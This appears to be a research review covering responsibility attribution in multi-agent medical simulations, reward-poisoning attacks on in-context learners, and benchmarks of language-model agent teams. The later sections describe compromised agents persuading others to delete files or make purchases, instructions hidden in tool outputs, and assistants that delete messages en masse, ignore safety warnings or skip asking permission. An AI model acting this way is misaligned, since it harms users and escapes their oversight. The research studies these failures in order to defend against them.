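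The researchers applied such definitions to teams in which each agent sees only part of the situation. They argue that an agent's responsibility should depend on how many actual causes it takes part in, and that a method for assigning responsibility should consider whether agents can manipulate their own share. In a simulation, different definitions of causality led to different shares of responsibility. Searching for all the causes takes a lot of computation, so Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, sped it up with a tree search like those used in game-playing programs.

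Even if changing an agent's action would have prevented harm, the reason may be how someone else would have responded. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, give the example of an AI that suggests treatment C for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient does badly, and would have done better if the AI had suggested treatment E. This may be because E is the better treatment, or because E is so obviously wrong that the clinician would have overridden it with something that works. In the second case, the counterfactual is little evidence for or against the AI.

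To separate these possibilities, the researchers work out what the clinician would have done if the AI had suggested E. They then return to the original episode, keep all the AI's actual choices, and replace the clinician's choices with those alternatives. Any change in the outcome is the *clinician-specific effect*. If the patient now recovers although the AI still suggests C, the benefit of suggesting E could have come entirely through the clinician. In their simulations, much of an action's effect often came through other agents.

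### Splitting one counterfactual in a sepsis simulator

In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) divided the total effect of a changed action between the agents' later behaviour and the environment. They tested this on a simulated sepsis patient. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight treatments and a simulated clinician accepts or overrides it. A trust parameter sets how often the clinician accepts. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

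In one failed episode, the clinician followed the AI's advice at step 10 and put the patient on mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had overridden the AI and given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the treatment would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 0.82. To find the agents' part of this effect, the researchers kept the original treatment at step 10 but let the AI and the clinician act from then on as they would have after the change. This gave a success probability of 0.374, or 45.6% of the effect. The other 0.446, or 54.4%, passed through the patient's condition.

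The two parts add up to the whole effect by construction, but the split depends on which change comes first. The method changes the later actions first and gives the environment whatever remains. It could instead change the treatment first, keep everyone's later actions as they were, and give the agents the remainder. If either change alone would have saved the patient, the first order assigns the whole effect to the agents and the second assigns it all to the environment. This is the drug allergy problem again, and the researchers use the Shapley value to handle such overlaps between agents but not between the agents and the environment.

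For a larger test, they generated 600 failed episodes and kept the 8,728 alternative actions whose estimated effect was at least 0.8. When the AI-specific and clinician-specific effects were measured separately and added, the sum differed from the agents' combined effect by as much as 95%, whereas the Shapley shares always add up to the combined effect. As the simulated clinician's trust in the AI rose, the clinician's share fell, reaching zero when the clinician accepted everything. A sensible method should behave this way, but the simulator has no correct division of responsibility to check the shares against.

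### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

All these numbers describe causal responsibility, which is how the outcome depends on what each agent did. Moral responsibility also depends on what an agent knew or could have foreseen. Triantafyllou and colleagues show how their decomposition could help in assessing it. In the step-10 example, suppose the clinician should have foreseen the treatment's effect on the patient but had never worked with this version of the AI and could not have predicted its later recommendations. Removing the part of the effect that passed through the AI leaves the clinician with 73.5% of the blame. This calculation requires an assumption about what the clinician should have foreseen, which is usually what people argue about.

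Legal responsibility depends on duties and standards of care, and can fall on a hospital or manufacturer that the model does not include. The papers borrow principles from law, such as Blackstone's, but their scores cannot be used to determine who is liable. Even if the AI has a large causal share in the death, its developer or the manager who bought it could be held responsible.

### What patient data cannot reveal

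The main objection to all this is that data alone cannot settle what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment. Suppose 50 out of 100 patients die under treatment C and 20 out of 100 similar patients die under treatment E. If everyone who would die under E would also die under C, E would have saved 30 of the 50 patients who died under C, or 60%. If none of them would die under C, E would have saved all 50. Both possibilities fit the data, and even a huge randomised trial could not distinguish them, because nobody gets both treatments in the same episode.

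The researchers get a single answer by assuming *noise monotonicity*. Roughly, they rank the possible outcomes and assume that better luck never leads to a worse outcome, whichever action the agent takes. In the example, this means E never kills anyone whom C would have saved, so the answer is 60%. They also assume that the random influences on different events are independent. This assumption can fail in a hospital, for instance if a clinician notices that a patient looks unwell and no one records it.

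Triantafyllou and colleagues reply that noise monotonicity does not restrict which environments or policies the model can describe, because some model with this property fits any of them. For the same reason, no amount of data on patients and treatments can show the assumption to be wrong. In the decomposition paper, the researchers accept that such assumptions often fail in practice and suggest reporting a range instead, which here would be 60% to 100%. The shares might then no longer add up to the whole effect. For a hospital inquiry, a range seems more useful than a precise split that depends on an untestable assumption.

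### Decisions that can be defended in advance

An agent can also learn to make decisions that it can support with evidence at the time, so no one has to reconstruct what might have happened. In *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, Sukovic and Radanovic (2024) trained treatment policies on a weighted mix of two rewards, one for the patient's outcome and one for how well the decision can be defended in a debate. Two trained agents debate by taking turns presenting facts about the patient in support of rival treatments, and a judge decides which treatment is better supported.

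Suppose treatment A has an outcome reward of 0.70 and a debate reward of 0.2, while treatment B has 0.68 and 0.9. If the debate reward has a weight of one tenth in the total, A scores 0.65 and B about 0.70. The agent therefore chooses B, giving up a little expected benefit for a decision that is much easier to defend. How much benefit it gives up depends on that weight.

The researchers used records of sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. The judge strongly preferred the resulting policies to one trained on outcomes alone, and their estimated performance was only very slightly lower. The estimate comes from past records, since nobody treated a patient with these policies.

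This is the only one of these studies to use data about real people. The others used mathematical or simulated partners, followers and clinicians, and even here a trained model stood in for the human judge. A policy trained on that model's judgments may also learn its mistakes. Finding out whether doctors or patients would find the policy's reasons convincing would require an experiment with them.

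## Experiments on trained models and language-model agents

Falsifying rewards after training does nothing to an ordinary policy, which no longer depends on them, but it can still mislead a model that learns from rewards in its input. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much poisoning hurts such a model and whether training can protect it. The paper first appeared in 2025 under the title *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning Recover From Reward Poisoning Attacks?*

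### Learning from rewards in the input

The researchers started from the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which Lee and co-authors introduced in 2023. DPT is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It trains on records from many different tasks, each listing an agent's actions and the rewards that followed, and learns to predict the best action for each task. On a new task, DPT starts with an empty record. It adds each action and its reward, and its choices improve as the record grows.

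In the main experiment, the model has 500 steps to choose among five actions whose average rewards lie between 0 and 1. The attacker can falsify the reward on a random 40% of steps and tries to minimize the model's true reward. If the attacker spreads its budget evenly, it can shift each action's reward by about 1.3 on those steps. An action that averages 0.9 can then appear to average 0.9 − 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.38, and one that averages 0.2 can appear to average 0.72.

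A learner that averages the rewards it receives would pick the wrong action. But the good action's rewards would cluster around 0.9 on most steps and around −0.4 on the others, and no real action in these tasks averages −0.4. A learner that has learned what the tasks normally look like can therefore discount the second cluster. Sasnauskas and colleagues think their method works partly for this reason. They ran 200 tasks in parallel, each with its own attacker. In each round, the attackers learned to do more damage, while the model learned to predict the truly best action from the falsified record.

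After 20 rounds, the model's regret was about 24 against attackers trained to defeat this kind of model. DPT without the extra training had a regret of 59 against its own attackers. Four standard algorithms, two of them designed to resist corrupted rewards, had regrets between 83 and 94 against theirs. With clean rewards, the extra training raised regret from 11.5 to 13, while the best standard algorithm had a regret of 8.7. The extra training did more harm in a gridworld, where it lowered total reward without an attack from 307 to 267. Under attack, total reward was 242, compared with 144 for plain DPT.

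The protection works best against attackers like those in training. When Sasnauskas and colleagues used an attacker that adapts to the model's behaviour, regret rose to 88. Training against adaptive attackers lowered this to 37 but raised regret against the simpler kind from 23 to 38. Random falsification also did more damage than the trained attacker, with a regret of 39, and all four standard algorithms performed slightly better against it than the model did.

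The method also needs someone to supply the best action for every training task. When the researchers substituted the second-best action 30% of the time, regret rose from 24 to 41. The best action is easy to look up in a simulator, but the developers of a real language app would not know it. Sasnauskas and colleagues argue that poisoning is also a problem for language-model agents, because web pages and tools can feed them false information. Their experiments used small networks trained from scratch.

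### One compromised agent in a team

An agentic system consists of one or more language models that use tools and exchange messages to carry out tasks. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) tested what happens when one agent in a system works against the rest. Their benchmark, BAD-ACTS, contains five systems: a travel planner, a personal assistant, a financial newsroom, a small software company and a group that debates the answer to a question. The travel planner has separate agents for planning, recommendations, weather, messages and tickets. The researchers simulated the tools, so the agents sent no real messages or payments.

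The researchers gave one agent a harmful goal that it could not achieve by itself, so it had to persuade another agent to act. The core dataset has 238 such goals, ranging from deleting a user's files to buying things without permission. The researchers checked and edited these by hand. Another 699 goals, which they filtered but did not edit, are for training attackers and defences. In one run, the recommendation agent got the messaging agent to write to the actor Leonardo DiCaprio in Barack Obama's name.

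The experiments compromised each agent in turn. The overall attack success rate counts a harmful action as achieved if any of these agents brought it about, and it ranged from 40% to 82% across eight models from 2024 and 2025. More capable models were often more vulnerable. The rate was 68% for a small version of Llama and 82% for a large one, and 62% for GPT-4o-mini and 76% for GPT-4.1. Qwen3, a model trained to reason at length, had the lowest overall rate, but its rate in travel planning was 95%, the highest of all.

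The most effective adversaries were the agents that hand out work, such as the travel planner's planning agent. Nöther and colleagues suggest this is because the other agents expect instructions from them, whereas a request to buy something looks odd coming from the weather agent.

An outsider who cannot take over an agent can still hide instructions in the user's request or in a tool's output. With the large Llama model, attacks through the request succeeded 64% of the time and attacks through tool output 31%, compared with 82% for a compromised agent. Part of that gap may exist because the compromised-agent attack gets one try for each agent in the team. But in *Risky-Bench* (2026), a separate test of seven agents, safety failures also increased substantially as the attacker's access grew, though they appeared even with very little access.

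As a defence, Nöther and colleagues added a *guardian agent* that reads the other agents' messages and stops the task if it detects an adversary. This cut the attacks' success rate by 27% to 63% in relative terms, depending on the model, with no significant loss of quality on ordinary tasks. The smallest cut was for GPT-4.1, and if that cut applies to the headline figure, attacks on GPT-4.1 would still succeed about 55% of the time. The researchers offer the guardian as a baseline for better defences.

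### Designing the team as a game

A guardian leaves the rest of the team as it was. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, had a language model redesign the whole team instead. They treat this as a leader-follower game, like the one between the car and its driver in Radanovic's earlier work. The designer commits to a design D, which specifies the agents, their instructions and tools, and who can send messages to whom. The adversary then responds with the most harmful attack it can find. The designer tries to maximise

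quality(D with no attack) + η × safety(D under the worst attack),

where η sets how much safety counts. Suppose one design scores 4.1 for quality and 3.8 for safety, and another scores 3.6 and 4.0. With η = 1, as in the experiments, the first wins by 7.9 to 7.6. With η = 3, the second wins by 15.6 to 15.5.

In each round of the game, the designer proposes a team. The team does its normal work, and a judge model scores the quality. The adversary, a different language model, then takes over one agent by rewriting its instructions and tries to cause harm, learning from its failures over 25 attempts. The designer receives the five most harmful attacks, works out why they succeeded and makes one change, such as adding a reviewer or rewriting an agent's instructions. After 25 rounds, the researchers keep the design with the best combined score.

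The starting teams already had two common safeguards, but these were not enough. Each agent had only the tools it needed, and a filter limited which tools a task could use. On a scale where 5 is safest, the travel planner scored 4.9 with no adversary and 1.7 under attack, which rose to about 3.8 after the redesign.

Nöther and colleagues then tested the finished designs against the targeted attacks from BAD-ACTS, in which the adversary must bring about a particular harmful action. The designer had not prepared for these attacks. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

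| System | Common safeguards | Guardian agent | MaMa design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 56% | 52% | 17% |
| Personal assistant | 39% | 31% | 15% |
| Financial articles | 9% | 6% | 5% |
| Code generation | 47% | 45% | 25% |

This is better evidence than the safety scores, because it relies on fixed rules to detect whether the harmful action took place. In the BAD-ACTS study, the results of such rules matched human reviewers' judgments on 98% of runs, compared with 80% for a language-model judge. MaMa's own judges did agree well with human ratings (0.88 for safety and 0.80 for quality, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the check covered only 50 runs.

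Many of the best designs split each risky action among at least three agents, so that one requests it, another drafts it and a third approves it. In the travel planner, the planning agent might ask for an email to a hotel, the messaging agent would write it, and a reviewer would have to approve it before it went out. A compromised agent has to deceive at least one other agent to do harm. The agents also monitor one another. If spam gets past the reviewer, for example, another agent sends an apology.

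Most of the designs stayed fairly safe when the adversary controlled up to three agents. With more than three, it often controlled over half the team, and safety fell steeply. The designer can plan for several adversaries from the start, but this lowers quality. The personal assistant's quality score fell from 3.4 to 1.5 when the designer planned for three adversaries instead of one. The paper describes the resulting systems as safer, but planning for three raised the safety scores in only two of the four systems and lowered them in the other two.

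Designing one system also took between two and five days on a server with two high-end graphics processors. The "worst attack" is only the worst that one language model found in 25 attempts, so a more skilful adversary might still defeat a MaMa design. Replacing the attacking model with a slightly stronger one gave broadly similar safety scores, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out. The poisoning theorems, by contrast, cover every attack within their assumptions.

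Nöther and colleagues assume that an attacker can rewrite an agent's instructions, although most real attackers have much less access. They argue that a team that survives this adversary is also likely to survive weaker ones and accidents such as an agent making things up. Their test with instructions hidden in tool outputs partly supports this. The attacks' success rate fell from 21% to under 1% in travel planning and from 46% to 24% for the personal assistant, but hardly changed in code generation, at about 10%. One possible reason is that a corrupted tool can mislead several agents at once, while the designer had prepared for a single compromised agent.

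### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also do damage when nobody is attacking it. *CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) studies agents modelled on OpenClaw, a personal assistant that works across a user's email, files and apps. Users customise it through text files containing its personality, its memory, facts about the user and a list of jobs to do at regular intervals. They can also install *skills*, files that explain how to use a particular service, such as a calendar or a loudspeaker.

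The researchers took the 473 most popular skills from ClawHub, a public repository, and had a language model propose harmful actions for each. Removing the less serious ones left 1,590 actions. The researchers then ran an automated search for configurations that would lead the agent to carry out each action without being told to. The search succeeded for 39.2% of the actions, and 75.1% of the skills had at least one configuration that led to harm. A separate judge model rated 91.8% of the successful configurations as benign, meaning they contained no direct instruction to do harm and no manipulative tricks.

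"Benign" overstates how harmless some of these configurations are. With a skill for the workplace chat app Slack, the agent deleted messages en masse under a configuration that emphasised tidiness, scheduled a regular clean-up and discouraged it from asking for confirmation. Many users might want the first two settings, but discouraging confirmation removes a safeguard.

Nöther and colleagues found four recurring causes of harm. One was that agents sometimes took a vague instruction in its most extreme sense and acted without checking, so some deleted files the user had never asked them to delete. Another was that agents made their own mistakes worse. For example, after an unclear instruction led an agent to message the wrong person, it sent a large number of follow-up emails.

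A third cause was conflict between the user's instructions and a safety warning. Agents often followed the user without mentioning the conflict. In one case, a tool's description warned against a command and gave a safer alternative. The agent retrieved this warning and used the unsafe command anyway.

The last cause was that agents running scheduled jobs were reluctant to contact the user for permission, so they went ahead without it. Of the successful configurations, 68.7% involved a change to the list of scheduled jobs. That figure also depends on how often the search edited the list, so it does not measure how much riskier scheduled work is.

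The main results also don't measure how often agents cause harm in daily use. The search could try up to 125 configurations and stopped at the first success. If each configuration had an independent 0.4% chance of causing the harmful action, 125 tries would find at least one success about 39% of the time. The real search was guided by near misses, so it could do better than random trial and error. A rate of 39.2% is therefore compatible with harm being rare among the configurations people use. To estimate the frequency, researchers would need a sample of real users' configurations and tasks.

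Software simulated the tools' replies and a language model played the user, so a real service might have stopped some of these actions or caused other failures. The study also tested one skill at a time, although real assistants often have many. The main experiment used Gemma 4, an open model from Google. On a smaller set of 25 skills, the search found harm for 72% to 92% of skills across five open models, so the problem is not limited to Gemma. The experiments did not include the leading closed models.

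On a set of 100 skills, the search found harmful behaviour for 80%, compared with 25% for instructions hidden in tool outputs and 3% for asking the agent to do harm. Nöther and colleagues conclude that a misconfigured agent is a much greater risk than one under outside attack. The comparison cannot establish that, because risk also depends on how often each situation arises. It does suggest that an agent's refusal of a harmful request is poor evidence that it will avoid the same action when nobody asks for it. Scanning the skill files would not solve this problem, because the harm depends on how the agent is set up when it uses them.

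### The case for publishing

All three studies of language-model agents could help attackers as well as defenders. Nöther and colleagues argue that safety researchers already know the scenarios in BAD-ACTS well, and that it is better to find weaknesses before such systems are widely used. They also argue that the adversary in MaMa needs more control over a system than most real attackers have, and that the benefit of safer designs outweighs the risk.

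The point about control is weaker than it looks, because an outsider could gain that control. The BAD-ACTS paper lists several ways, including through a corrupted copy of a model or, if marketplaces for agents become common, by selling the victim a compromised agent.

The argument for publishing CONTRA is that the configurations it finds require no malicious intent, so users could already be creating them by accident, and keeping the results secret would not protect those users. Nöther and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the method to misconfigure agents deliberately. They plan to inform ClawHub's maintainers before releasing the full results, including the configurations that led to harm. The paper tests no defences, so the maintainers would have to work out their own.
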